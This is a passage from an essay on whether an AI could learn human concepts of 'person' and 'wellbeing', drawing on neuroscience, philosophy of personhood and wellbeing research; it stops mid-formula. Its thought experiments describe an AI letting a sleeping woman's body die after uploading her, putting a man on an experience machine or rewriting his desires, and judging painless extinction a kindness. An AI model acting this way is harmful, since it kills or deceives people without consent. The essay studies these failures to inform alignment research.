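*Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, a 2022 essay by the AI researcher Alex Turner, offers an explanation for why evolution would supply only crude detectors. Signals from the eye reach the brain in much the same places in everybody, so genes can build a simple face detector there before a baby has learned anything. A concept such as "person" forms later, from experience, and different brains may store it in different places and forms. If nothing fixes in advance where thoughts about people will occur in the brain, genes cannot include a circuit that detects them.

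Turner noticed that AI developers and evolution face the same difficulty, which Wentworth calls "pointing to the thing". Suppose developers want an AI to value trees and are confident that it will learn what a tree is. Before training, they don't know where in the network the concept will form, so they can't write a program that finds it and rewards the AI for having more trees.

Turner considers whether the brain might always put the concept of a person in the same place relative to simpler visual concepts, so that a built-in circuit could locate it. He thinks people who are blind from birth are good evidence against this. Their brains develop differently, so the circuit would miss the concept, yet they care about other people as much as anyone else does. He first put the chance that evolution had solved the problem in a way like this below 4 per cent. His later estimate, for access to several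 interesting mental events, was about 8 per cent, which he then lowered to 3.

In the discussion below the essay, one commenter replied that evolution has solved the problem many times with a temporary stand-in. A chick's older brain circuits detect something like a large, nearby, moving thing, which is normally a parent. The chick then learns in detail what its parent looks like, and afterwards follows only that parent. The built-in circuit therefore has to pick out the right object only for a short time. A chick that meets a human or a glider during that time may follow that instead. The commenter suggested that human attraction and empathy develop similarly, from crude cues such as facial expressions and tone of voice.

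Turner agreed that this happens but denied that it refutes him. The chick's circuit responds to what the chick sees, so genes never locate a learned concept. Much of this disagreement is about what counts as access. Other commenters objected that animals had systems for regulating hunger, fear and reproduction long before complex brains existed, and that newer parts of the brain learn partly by predicting what these systems will do. A thought about a dangerous stranger can therefore set off an old fear response even if no gene locates the concept "stranger". Turner accepted that he should have discussed this, but saw no firm evidence that it gives genes access to abstract ideas.

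*The heritability of human values* uses behaviour genetics to criticise Turner's wider theory. Even if genes affect what people value, they need not specify those values. They can affect how readily someone learns something without containing what is learned, as presumably happens with skill in mathematics. In principle, genes might also specify a few rough examples, and the brain could then connect its reward system to whichever learned concept fitted them best. This would choose the right concept for ordinary cases but leave its boundary undefined in strange ones.

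If Turner is roughly right, evolution did not give us the concept of a person, and babies must learn it from experience. That supports the optimists' claim about concepts. It gives much less support to their hope about care, because the version of the essay on Turner's website does not explain why people nearly always care about others when no gene can reward the thought of them. The explanation probably involves many built-in rewards, such as a face that soothes and a voice that brings food, and a language model has none of them. Carlsmith points out that concepts come before motives in a model, which gives it one advantage over the chick, whose detector has to work before the chick knows anything. But the model could still become attached to its raters' approval, as the chick does to the glider.

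### Learning from a child's view

Researchers can now give a network video of roughly what a baby sees, without also giving it the baby's detectors. People are prominent in such video. In 2016 Caitlin Fausey, Swapnaa Jayaraman and Linda Smith analysed 143 hours of it from cameras worn on the head by 34 infants. Faces filled much of the view in the early months, and hands, mostly touching objects, became more common later.

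Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake (2024) trained networks on up to 200 hours of video from one child, with no labels and nothing built in about faces or people. The networks learned broad categories, and on a range of visual tests the best of them averaged about 70 per cent of the performance of a strong network trained on a large, well-organised collection of photographs. Wai Keen Vong, Lake and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 61 hours of video from a single child, together with the words that adults were saying at the time. The network matched a word such as "ball" or "crib" to the correct one of four pictures 61.6 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent by chance.

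These results make it more plausible that a general learner could find people in a child's experience, though neither study set out to test for a concept of a person. Bria Long and colleagues (2024) collected 493 hours of sharper video from many children. Networks improved with more of this footage, but they still did worse on visual tests than networks trained on carefully chosen pictures.

Such networks have no built-in preferences of their own, but they get some of the benefit of the baby's through the video, which also makes it harder to treat them as learners without detectors. A baby turns its head towards faces, and the camera turns with it. Adults also lean in, smile and hold things up because they know a baby is watching. Training a network on video from a camera fixed to the cot would be a fairer test.

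An earlier computer model shows how much a crude hint can help. In 2012 Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman gave a program ordinary videos and one built-in rule, to notice when a moving thing touched something still and made it move. The rule does not mention people, and a rolling ball can satisfy it. But in everyday scenes the moving thing is usually a hand, and from these events the program learned to recognise hands in general, and then to work out where people were looking. The rule worked better than the alternatives the researchers tried.

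## Personhood: one category or several

A learner that can find faces, hands and moving bodies has much of what it needs to pick out humans, but it may still not know which beings are persons. Being human depends mainly on descent or close resemblance to other humans, while being a person usually depends on abilities such as remembering one's past, reasoning, or answering for one's actions. Dennett, in *Conditions of Personhood* (1976), points out that we normally ignore the difference because the only persons we know are human and we count almost all humans as persons. He jokes that it would be a sort of racism for a reader to take offence at being called only "probably" human, since what matters is being a person.

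An AI's training data would contain the same overlap, so its inherited care could turn out to be for humans or for persons.

### What makes something a person

John Locke gave the classic account in the late seventeenth century, defining a person as a thinking being that is aware of itself as the same being at different times. On this account, if a prince's memories moved into a cobbler's body, the person in that body would be the prince, even though the human animal would still be the cobbler. Locke called "person" a forensic term because it settles who should answer for an action.

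The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that being a person requires having desires about one's own desires. An addict, for example, may crave heroin and also want the craving not to control him. Frankfurt called a creature that doesn't care which of its desires it acts on a "wanton", and put small children and all non-human animals in this class. P. F. Strawson's account is much broader. He defined a person as a single thing with both states of consciousness and bodily features, so we can say both that it is in pain and that it weighs ten stone. Critics have often complained that this includes every animal that can feel.

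Dennett combines several of these ideas in six conditions:

1. A person is rational.
2. We can explain what it does by its beliefs and desires.
3. Others treat it as something with beliefs and desires.
4. It can treat others the same way.
5. It can communicate in language.
6. It is conscious in a special way, which lets it examine its own reasons.

The first three conditions go together, and a chess computer meets them, as does a potted ivy that "wants" the light. The fourth is harder to establish. In one dog owner's story, a dog who wanted her master's chair scratched at the front door, and when he got up to let her out, she ran back and took the chair. She may have meant to deceive him, but she may only have learned that scratching brought him to the door. Language, the fifth condition, requires more, because a speaker intends the listener to recognise what the speaker is trying to do.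 The sixth condition makes responsibility possible, since it is fair to blame only someone who could have listened to reasons.

Dennett does not claim that meeting all six conditions is enough to be a person. He thinks "person" describes an ideal that humans only approximate, so any threshold for counting as one would be arbitrary. When somebody does something terrible, the evidence of their guilt can also make us doubt that they are a person.

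The philosopher Eric Olson asks what we are, rather than what a person is. His view, *animalism*, is that each of us is a human animal. That animal existed before it could think and may go on living in a vegetative state, so it is a person for part of its life, much as it might be a student for part of its life. Olson's view leaves open whether a robot could also be a person.

Ifeanyi Menkiti, a Nigerian philosopher, argued in 1984 that in African thought the community makes someone a person. People become persons gradually by carrying out their obligations to others, and they can fail to become one. As evidence, he cited English speakers calling a baby "it", and African communities mourning a child with much less ceremony than an old person. Gyekye (2002), in *Person and community in African thought*, replies that Akan, a Ghanaian language, uses the same pronoun for a baby, an old man and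 a dog. He says the Akan restrain their grief for a child because they fear that too much would make the mother infertile or prevent the child from being reborn.

When Akan speakers say that a cruel or selfish man is "not a person", Gyekye takes them to be judging his character. He argues that people can fail to achieve social status, but not personhood, because they are persons by virtue of their capacity for reason and moral judgement. The community develops that capacity but doesn't create it. In his view, babies are persons because, unlike colts, they will grow into it.

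### Would other minds need the category?

Any mind that lives among other agents has to predict them, and often has to bargain with them or hold them to account. The best way to play against a good chess computer is to assume that it wants to win. To bargain, a mind needs to know whether the other party understands an offer and can keep a promise. To decide whether blame is worthwhile, it needs to know whether the other party will respond to reasons. Humans, aliens and AIs would all face these tasks, so they might all distinguish beings that can bargain and be held to account from those that can't. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) proposes conditions for personhood that fit this argument well: agency, theory of mind (the ability to represent what others think) and self-awareness.

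The argument is much weaker for an AI that nobody can resist, because it has no need to bargain. It may not need the category for prediction either. Dennett notes that we have less reason to credit something with beliefs when it behaves irrationally, especially if we can also explain its behaviour mechanically. People can rarely explain one another that way, but a far more capable AI might. It could still find it more efficient to think in terms of beliefs and desires. Even so, the category it needed would be something like "agent who can make a deal", which excludes babies.

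### How people judge minds

Psychologists have found that ordinary people also separate the ability to act from the ability to feel. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, analysed 2,399 online surveys about 13 characters, including a baby, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a chimpanzee, a robot and God. Each survey asked one question, such as which character could feel more pain, about all 78 possible pairs. The researchers then checked which of 18 mental capacities tended to go together.

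"Dimensions of Mind Perception" found that people judge minds along two dimensions. *Experience* includes hunger, fear, pain and joy, and *Agency* includes self-control, planning, memory and morality. Respondents thought God had a great deal of Agency but little Experience. The more Agency a character seemed to have, the more respondents thought it deserved punishment for causing a death (a correlation of 0.82, against 0.22 for Experience). Their reluctance to harm a character correlated much more strongly with its Experience (0.85, against 0.26 for Agency). An AI could therefore learn whom people hold responsible and still be wrong about whom they want to protect.

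Later studies have found different numbers of dimensions. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, asked each person to judge one or two beings, such as a beetle or a robot, on 40 capacities. Based on the answers, the capacities fell into three groups, which they called body, heart and mind. When they used the earlier method of comparing characters, they found the original two dimensions. People may therefore use one scheme to compare beings and another to think about what a mind contains.

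Tzelios, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception*, had students rate at least 40 entities, from infants and people with dementia to gorillas and Google, on a short list of capacities. A single dimension explained 80 to 85 per cent of the variation. The 2007 study found two dimensions, but the first explained 88 per cent and the second only 8 per cent, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. An AI that ignored the second dimension would still lose an important distinction, between the beings people blame and the beings they are reluctant to hurt.

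Most of this research used participants from a few rich countries. *Beliefs About the Development of Mental Life* cites evidence that adults and children in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu distinguish bodily sensation from cognition. These groups differ over whether emotions such as love belong with the body, with the mind or in a category of their own. Cultures also differ about which things have minds. According to *Semantic Differential Scale Method Can Reveal Multi-Dimensional Aspects of Mind Perception*, some Japanese people believe that dolls and scissors develop minds after long use, and hold a memorial ceremony before throwing them away.

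### Where the criteria come apart

In a typical adult, all the criteria for being a person occur together. Infants can suffer, but they cannot keep promises or want to have different desires, so Frankfurt's account excludes them. Gyekye includes them because of what they will become, but that reasoning does not cover a woman with advanced dementia, whose abilities will not return. Locke's test suggests that if she has forgotten her wedding, she may no longer be the person who got married. On Olson's account, she is the same individual because she is the same animal.

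Great apes feel pain and fear, which is enough to make them persons on Strawson's account. In 2014 a New York appeals court refused to treat a chimpanzee named Tommy as a legal person because, it said, chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties. Babies can't bear them either, but the court answered that human beings collectively can. The court therefore started with a test of capacities but relied on species membership to include babies.

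Corporations are nearly the opposite case. They can sign contracts and pay fines, but they feel nothing beyond what the people in them feel. Dennett notes that the political philosopher John Rawls allowed business firms, churches and nations to be among the persons he imagined agreeing on principles of justice. A river has neither Agency nor Experience, yet New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 to recognize the local Māori people's relationship with it. Human representatives act on its behalf.

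Cases like these fit the view in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) that personhood is a bundle of obligations that a community confers, and that it can confer some of them without the others. If that is right, a learner would find no category of persons in the world unless it studied people's decisions. The AI's community would also matter, since a society of AIs could confer personhood on different beings than humans do.

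*Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that an AI could be a person on Rawls's conception without being able to feel anything. Such an AI would differ from people in what makes it the same individual over time and in what it needs to go on existing, so the paper does not conclude that people should treat it as they treat one another. But if an AI with a slight concern for persons adopted this conception, it might count millions of other AIs as persons, and its concern would then have to cover them as well as us.

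### When people deny humanity to others

People do not apply "human" equally to all groups of people. Around 2000, the Belgian psychologist Jacques-Philippe Leyens and his colleagues found that people more readily attribute feelings they consider uniquely human, such as nostalgia and remorse, to their own group than to other groups. In 2015, Nour Kteily, Emile Bruneau and their colleagues showed Americans the familiar drawing of an ape becoming an upright human and asked them to place various groups on it. On average, they placed Arabs and Muslims lower than Americans. Tzelios and colleagues cite research that links denying minds to others with support for genocide.

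It is less clear that anyone in these studies had a different concept of "human". Someone can put a group low on the drawing as an insult while knowing that its members are human. Florence Enock, Harriet Over and their colleagues reported in 2021 that people attribute uniquely human traits to rival groups when the list of traits includes unpleasant ones. Hatred often depends on seeing the other side as persons who chose to do wrong, and Dennett quotes Thomas Nagel's remark that extreme hostility is compatible with treating someone as a person. The greater danger for inherited care is that an AI could learn from human writing exactly who is human and also learn to care less about some of them.

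### A woman and her copy

Suppose an AI scans the brain of Ana, a healthy woman, while she sleeps. It runs a simulation detailed enough to talk, remember and plan as she would. The copy needs far less matter and energy than her body, so the AI keeps the copy running and lets her body die. Has the AI looked after Ana?

The copy is a person by Locke's test, and it has a claim to be Ana because it remembers her life. But the sleeping woman has the same memories, and two separate beings cannot both be the one who went to bed. When the AI removes the body, this difficulty goes away because only the copy is left.

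The copy also passes Frankfurt's test, because if Ana wished she cared less about money, the copy has the same wish about itself. It meets Dennett's conditions as well as she did, and he says that a person need not have been born. But these two accounts concern what makes something a person, and do not settle when a later person is the same one as an earlier person. An AI that used them to count persons would find one before the scan and one after the body's death, and might conclude that no person had been lost.

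Strawson's account is harder for the copy to satisfy, because the copy has no height or weight of its own unless we count the computer or a simulated body. The AI could meet this requirement by giving the copy a robot body. On Olson's view, Ana is the animal in the bed. The copy may be a person, but it is a new one, and Ana dies when her body dies.

For Menkiti, much would depend on how other people received the copy. If it kept doing Ana's job and looking after her mother, it might in time earn the standing she had. Gyekye's emphasis on reason and moral judgement also supports counting the copy as a person, although he mentions the Akan belief that each person has a soul from God, which a scan might not reproduce. But on his account the sleeping Ana is a person too, whatever the community thinks of her copy.

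Nearly all these accounts count Ana as a person while she sleeps, so the AI can defend what it did only by claiming that she lives on in the copy. A psychological view of personal identity could support this claim. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* from 2020, 44 per cent of the philosophers who answered accepted or leaned towards such a view, and 19 per cent towards a biological one. The AI's position would still be a minority one. When asked about replacing a brain with a digital emulation, 27 per cent said the person would survive and 54 per cent said the person would die.

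An AI could also find support for either answer in people's reactions to imaginary cases. *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* discusses two cases Bernard Williams published in 1970. Readers tend to think a person follows their memories and character into another body, but stays with the original body when its psychology changes. In a survey of 1,007 people, Laakasuo found the least moral approval of uploading among those who believed in a soul or an afterlife and also felt strongly that their existence mattered. An AI that relied only on philosophers' arguments could easily overlook this pattern.

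Gäb (2023) explains in *Should You Upload Your Mind?* that the hope of surviving an upload depends on assuming that a person is a mind and that a mind is a pattern of information that can run on any suitable machine. He doubts that these assumptions are enough. He wants to know whether any future experiences will be his, and he thinks nobody has a theory that could settle that. He still says a dying person should probably accept the offer, because they have nothing to lose, but this reason doesn't apply to Ana, who was healthy.

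The AI could have woken Ana and asked her. Once her body is dead, the AI can ask only the copy, which remembers falling asleep as Ana and will probably say that it is Ana.

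## Wellbeing as an evaluative concept

An AI could keep everyone alive, in their own body, and still do them little good if it didn't know what was good for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Well-Being* defines wellbeing as how well a life goes for the person living it. This differs from moral goodness, since giving money to charity may be morally good without being good for the giver.

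A learner can find the concept "cat" without caring about cats, because cats have so much in common that grouping them improves its predictions. "Doing well" seems different, because it depends partly on what is worth having. Two observers could agree about every fact of a man's life, including his moods, his wishes and what his friends think of him, and still disagree about whether he is doing well. Neither would predict anything wrongly as a result, so a learner that only had to predict the world would have no reason to prefer either answer.

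This objection, unlike Yudkowsky's point about reflective concepts, doesn't depend on the AI having an alien mind. Even if the objection is right, an AI could learn what people *call* wellbeing, since a model trained on human writing has to predict what people will say about a life. But people disagree about wellbeing, most of all about the kinds of life that only a very powerful AI could give them.

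### Three theories and a deceived man

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit divided theories of wellbeing into three families. According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. According to desire theories, it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. According to objective list theories, certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people even if they neither want nor enjoy them. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* calls Parfit's classification the standard one but argues for a more detailed one.

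Suppose Martin is contented and believes that his wife and children love him. They despise him and stay for his money, but hide it so well that he never finds out. A hedonist has to say that Martin is as well off as a man whose family does love him, because the two lives feel the same. On a desire theory Martin is worse off, since he wants to be loved and not just to feel loved. He is also worse off on most objective-list theories, because he lacks both love and knowledge of his own situation.

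Now suppose an AI connects Martin to Robert Nozick's (1974) experience machine, which gives him whatever experiences he would value most without his knowing that he is on it. The AI supplies a simulated family who seem to adore him. If Martin enjoys this more than his old life, hedonism counts it as an improvement. A desire theory does not, because he still wants a real family to love him. But if the AI altered his desires until he wanted only what the machine provides, he would be doing extremely well on the simplest desire theory, which counts only what someone wants now. On an objective list theory, his ignorance would still make his life worse, but he might have the good of love if the AI made the simulated family conscious and truly fond of him.

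The theories rarely disagree this much about ordinary lives. People who are loved usually feel loved, want to be loved and know that they are. A deception as thorough as the one in Martin's case is hard to keep up for years, and nobody can yet rewrite another person's desires. A model trained on ordinary lives could therefore learn any of the three concepts and give nearly the same answers. The difference would matter once the AI could build the machine, because that might well be an easier way to satisfy its concept than getting Martin's real family to love him.

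Philosophers have refined the theories to deal with counterexamples, but the refined versions face counterexamples too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a boy who is so angry with his mother for keeping him from a nightclub that he wants to shoot himself. To avoid saying that this would be good for him, a desire theorist can consider his desires over his whole life, or only those he would have if he knew all the facts. But a brilliant mathematician who knew all the facts might still want above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that this would be the best life for her, while others find that conclusion absurd.

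Hedonists can also explain why people dislike the experience machine. We get more pleasure from life if we care about other things for their own sake, so we might reject the machine even if hedonism were true. An AI that learned from human writing that most people would refuse the machine would still not know which theory of wellbeing was right.

### Separating the description from the praise

The philosopher Bernard Williams used the term *thick concepts* for concepts that both describe and evaluate. Calling someone courageous describes how they face danger and also praises them, whereas calling something good praises it without describing it much. "Wellbeing" is thick because wellbeing is good to have and also involves particular things, such as being reasonably healthy and not being lonely.

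If the descriptive and evaluative parts of a concept were separable, an AI could learn the description by prediction, and its developers would only have to make it favour whatever fitted. The philosopher R. M. Hare thought the two parts were separable. On his view, someone who saw nothing admirable in courage could still pick out the same brave acts as everyone else. John McDowell argued in 1981 that the parts often can't be separated. Kindness can mean telling a friend the truth on one occasion and keeping quiet on another, and kind acts may have nothing in common except that they are kind. An outsider who didn't see the point of kindness could memorise old examples but would not know which new acts were kind.

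Language models are in some ways like McDowell's outsider, and they apply concepts like kindness to new examples rather well. Their success counts against the strongest form of his claim, unless they have also learned the point of kindness from human writing. It doesn't show that a simple description underlies the concept.

Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka proposed an intermediate position in 2009. On their analysis, to call a distribution of wealth "just" is to say, roughly, that it has some properties of a certain general type and that these properties make it good. The description limits which properties could count, but identifying them takes a value judgement. If "wellbeing" works like this, an AI could learn that it concerns people's health, feelings and relationships and still have to judge how much each matters.

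### Mixed claims

Psychologists, doctors and economists study wellbeing despite these disputes. The philosopher of science Anna Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, calls many of their findings *mixed claims*. These are empirical claims about causes or correlations in which the definition of at least one variable assumes a value judgement. "Long commutes are associated with lower wellbeing" is an example. A researcher cannot use data about commuters to decide whether to measure their wellbeing by their moods, their satisfaction with life or how well they function.

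This choice limits what researchers can find. A psychologist who relies on life-satisfaction questionnaires will never discover that someone who complains constantly is doing well, and one who measures only pleasure will never discover that a tortured artist is.

Ernest Nagel argued in 1961 that scientists could keep value judgements out of their work by estimating how far a life meets a standard without endorsing that standard. A psychologist would then claim only that *if* wellbeing means functioning well over a lifetime, happiness can sometimes reduce it. Alexandrova replies that someone still has to choose which standards to study. Scientists can't simply adopt their community's standard, because people within a community disagree. They can't test every standard either, since philosophers and religious thinkers have proposed so many, including knowledge of God. Leaving the choice to philosophers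 would waste what scientists have learned about values from facts. Developmental psychologists, for example, consider attachment crucial to a child's wellbeing partly because they know what happens to orphans in institutions.

Some philosophers reply that scientists lose nothing by stating their claims conditionally, and that mixed claims need no special account of objectivity. Alexandrova agrees that the science can be objective, but thinks this requires researchers to make hidden value judgements explicit, check whether they hold up when people disagree, and consult the people concerned. A good example of a value judgement that its holder no longer notices comes from a British Treasury economist who, she reports, told a civil servant that cost-benefit analysis "is what evaluation means".

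Objectivity of this kind gives the public a reason to trust a measure of wellbeing. But the natural abstraction hypothesis requires that very different learners arrive at the same concept without consulting anyone. Alexandrova's work gives little reason to expect that, especially since she thinks the right definition changes with its purpose. CRASSH's *Anna Alexandrova on measuring well being and alternatives to technocracy* describes her interest in theories for particular people in particular situations. A theory of child wellbeing might use stages of development, while one for palliative care might use signs of physical discomfort. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Philosophy of Well-Being*, she contrasts this approach with that of most analytic philosophers.

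A concept that changes with context can still be learnable. People use "tall" differently for children and buildings without difficulty. An AI could learn from human writing which standard of wellbeing people apply to a dying patient and which to a toddler. It would have less evidence about what standard to apply to a person whose mind it had enlarged a thousandfold, because people have never needed one for such a case.

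### Naturalist answers

Naturalists about value think that facts about human beings settle what is good for them. Richard Boyd, who explained species as clusters of properties that mechanisms keep together, gave a similar account of moral goodness in 1988. On his account, people need things like love, friendship, cooperation and control over their own lives. These goods usually support one another, and social arrangements such as mutual respect help keep them together. Boyd defines goodness by this cluster, so a learner that studied human societies could discover it much as a biologist discovers a species.

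In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons objected to Boyd's view by imagining a planet like Earth where people use "good" to guide their choices, as we do, but the word tracks a somewhat different cluster. They argued that if Boyd were right, we and the people there would be talking about different things when we argued about what was good, yet it seems that we would really disagree. Philosophers still debate what this proves. Whether the difference counts as a disagreement hardly matters for an AI's care, because an AI whose "doing well" tracked a different cluster would promote that cluster either way.

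Michael Bishop's network theory, which he set out in a 2015 book, applies more directly to wellbeing. It holds that people do well to the extent that their feelings, attitudes, habits and successes form self-sustaining networks. For example, a woman who joins a choir might make friends there and become more cheerful, which makes her better company and brings her more friends. The theory fits the idea that wellbeing is a natural abstraction, because a learner could notice that the parts of such a network rise and fall together without first deciding which of them are worth having.

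But loneliness and low spirits also sustain each other, so the theory needs a way to tell good networks from bad ones. Bishop distinguishes them largely by whether the states in the network feel good, or whether the person or their culture values them. An AI could learn these facts, but somebody still has to decide that they are the right test. Martin is also a problem for the theory, because his belief that his family love him may keep him cheerful and generous for decades, and much of his network would then work as well as if they did love him.

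*After Orthogonality*, an essay in The Gradient about AI and virtue, gives a different kind of answer by comparing flourishing with health. A healthy tiger tends to remain healthy, because its body repairs itself and it can hunt. Similarly, good mathematics tends to lead to more of it, and the essay suggests that kindness is a robust virtue when people can spread it by being kind. It argues that such concepts are natural for agents that take part in these practices, but not for agents that treat flourishing as a quantity to maximise. If that is right, whether an AI finds our concept natural depends on how it makes decisions as well as on the world. The essay admits that a tendency to sustain itself does not fully define health. This tendency can't fully define flourishing either, since feuds also sustain themselves.

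Health and suffering may have a firmer basis in biology. In the 1970s Christopher Boorse defined health as normal functioning, meaning that each part of the body makes at least its typical contribution to survival and reproduction for an organism of that species, age and sex. A learner could work out what functioning is normal from physiology. But a man who has had a vasectomy and is happy with it no longer has normal reproductive function. The learner could tell from biology that his function has changed, but not whether the change is bad for him.

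Pain is harder to dismiss as a matter of opinion. It makes animals of many species protect their injuries, and people born unable to feel it often hurt themselves badly. Any learner that studied animals would have good reason to represent pain. This is less obvious for humiliation or boredom, which are less closely connected to bodily damage.

### What people do when they judge a strange future

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives a version of the objection about AI. He points out that "human flourishing" is largely another way of saying "good". To decide whether some strange future would count as flourishing, people imagine it from several angles, notice how they feel about it, and say yes if it seems good all things considered. The concept appears to extend easily to new cases only because people bring all their moral feeling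 and reasoning to each one.

An AI might instead have learned "human flourishing" as a bundle of associations. If a new technology produced a case that fit only some of them, the AI would have no human reactions of its own to consult. It might form a preference almost at random, or replace the confused old concept with new ones it didn't care about. Byrnes expects this to lead to mistakes that would look blatant to us.

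Readers of the post thought Byrnes underrated current models. One pointed out that Anthropic's Claude Opus models already reason in detail about unfamiliar situations, using moral intuitions acquired from text and later training. This reader would rather have a being with Claude's morality rule the world than a randomly chosen human. Another guessed that Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, would come closer than most humans to judging possible futures as Byrnes would after a day's reflection. But this second reader still thought that letting a model like that control the future would probably be bad.

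Byrnes had anticipated part of this reply. The internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so a case that sounds exotic may not be new to a language model. A truly new case would be as strange to us as the modern world would be to an ancient Egyptian. He also thinks current models are basically fine because they learned by imitating people, but he expects imitation to have less influence as developers rely more on training by reward. Still, the first reader's comment made him suspect that he had been thinking about the matter partly in the wrong way.

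The readers' point is persuasive for models that have absorbed human moral argument, as the young model in the opening case has. A model can learn how people reason about cases as well as what they conclude, and then apply that reasoning to a case nobody has described. Its conclusion would still depend on whose reasoning it applied. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that even under reasonably good conditions we should not expect people to converge on wanting to promote whatever is really good. If thoughtful people would reach different conclusions, then an AI guided by human reflection has several possible meanings of "flourishing" to aim at.

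Byrnes's research explores giving AIs something like human social instincts, so that they would have reactions to consult. But in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he says one possible failure is that the AI would end up with the wrong "moral circle" and care about the wrong set of beings.

### Whether severe harm is a more natural category

The three theories disagree about Martin, but they agree that torture is bad for its victims. It hurts, its victims desperately want it to stop, and it destroys health and trust, which are on most objective lists. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues write in *Positive Alignment* (2026) that avoiding harm is "easier, measurable, and justifiable regardless of the values at stake", but they think AI developers should do more than that. They compare AI safety with twentieth-century psychology, whose researchers learned a great deal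 about mental illness but could not tell from this alone what a good life is.

Biology suggests why harm might be easier to recognise than flourishing. A monk and a footballer may flourish in almost entirely different ways, but both will die within days without water. A living body has to keep its temperature, fluids and much else within narrow limits, and starvation, burns and infections all push it outside them. Many different learners could discover those limits, but they would have more trouble discovering which kind of life would be better for a particular person.

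Severe harm is therefore probably the more natural category for people as they are now, but a powerful AI could still separate its components. After certain kinds of brain damage, people can feel pain without minding it, so an AI might learn to injure people without distressing them. What is bad for people is also not simply the opposite of what is good for them. If knowledge is good for people, for example, it isn't clear whether the corresponding harm is ignorance or false belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most philosophers have focused on what is good for people and have only recently paid more attention to what is bad for them.

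Death is the most important difficulty. A person who dies painlessly in their sleep does not suffer, but most people think death still harms them, usually because they lose the good life they would have had. An AI would need some idea of what makes life good to follow that explanation. Epicurus disagreed with the common view, arguing that death cannot harm us because we no longer exist when it comes. The philosopher David Benatar argues that existence is always bad overall for those who have it. An AI that understood suffering much better than the good things in life might agree with Benatar and conclude that painless extinction would be a kindness, even though nearly everyone it killed had wanted to go on living.

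## Whether measures of wellbeing agree across cultures

Economists and psychologists have been measuring wellbeing for more than fifty years without agreeing on what it is. If answers to differently worded questions reflect a single underlying quantity across very different societies, that would be some evidence that wellbeing is a natural abstraction, despite philosophical disputes about it. There is fairly good evidence for such a quantity within countries, but much less evidence that it is the same quantity in every country.

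### What the questionnaires ask

The OECD, whose guidelines many governments follow, divides subjective wellbeing into three parts (Lomas, Koga and colleagues, 2026, *Exploring associations of three evaluative subjective wellbeing measures*). *Life evaluation* is a person's considered judgement of their life, *affect* is how they feel, and *eudaimonia* is their sense of worth, meaning and purpose. A hedonist would care most about affect. Life evaluation is closer to what a desire theorist cares about, and many objective list theories would include purpose.

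Researchers mostly measure life evaluation with one of two questions. For Cantril's ladder, people imagine a ladder with the best possible life for them at step 10 and the worst at step 0, then say which step they are on. For the other question, they rate how satisfied they are with life as a whole, also from 0 to 10. The World Happiness Report ranks countries by the ladder, while the OECD recommends the satisfaction question. Psychologists often use the longer Satisfaction With Life Scale, which has five statements, such as "In most ways my life is close to my ideal."

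If these measures track one thing, they should agree with one another and predict outcomes that the questionnaires don't ask about. *Life satisfaction around the world* (Swami, Stieger and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that links life satisfaction to mortality, physical health and success at work. These links show that the answers are not just noise, but a questionnaire about health or money would probably predict such outcomes too. The same score should also mean the same thing in different groups, a property called *measurement invariance*.

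### How far the measures agree

The largest recent source of evidence is the Global Flourishing Study, which is designed to survey the same people every year for five years. Its first wave covered 202,898 people in 22 countries and territories, with a nationally representative sample in each. *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril’s Ladder* (Padgett, Felton and colleagues, 2026) uses this study to compare the two life-evaluation questions. Averaged across countries, life satisfaction correlated at 0.71 with happiness, 0.52 with meaning and purpose, 0.46 with both health and close relationships, 0.34 with financial security, and 0.30 with self-rated good character.

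The ladder did worse in every country. Its correlation with happiness, for example, was 0.59. Padgett and colleagues cite a study in which people answering the ladder question thought mainly about money and status, perhaps because of the image of climbing. So two questions that ask people to judge their lives overall can make them think about different things.

The average correlation between life satisfaction and the other answers also varied between countries, from 0.24 in Kenya to 0.72 in Hong Kong. The good things in life may occur together more often in Hong Kong, or people there may be more inclined to give similar numbers to every question. The correlations cannot distinguish between these explanations, because each set of answers comes from a single person.

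Researchers can get around part of this problem by also asking someone who knows the person well. In 2009 Schneider and Schimmack combined 44 samples, with 8,897 participants, and found an average correlation of 0.42 between people's reports of their own wellbeing and other people's reports of it. Agreement was better for life satisfaction and happiness than for unpleasant feelings, which may be easier to hide. Schneider, Schimmack and Petrican later studied 922 people in pairs of friends or partners. Agreement rose during the first three years of a relationship and then levelled off at about 0.34. It would hardly rise with time if people learned nothing about each other's lives, so their reports must reflect something real. But even a close friend's report leaves a lot of uncertainty about how the person would answer.

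### How many indicators it takes

A natural latent has to be redundant, meaning that each part of the evidence is enough to work it out. A correlation of 0.42 is too low for a single report to do this, but a group of reports might. Suppose that every indicator of a person's wellbeing is a mixture of one shared factor L and an error of its own:

Xᵢ = √r × L + √(1 − r) × Eᵢ

L, the errors and the indicators are all scaled to a variance of 1, and the errors are unrelated to L and to one another. Any two indicators then correlate at r, because L is all they have in common. Each indicator correlates with L at √r, so it accounts for (√r)² = r of L's variance. With r = 0.42, that is 42 per cent.

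Averaging several indicators keeps L but makes the errors partly cancel. The share of L's variance that k indicators fix is:

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

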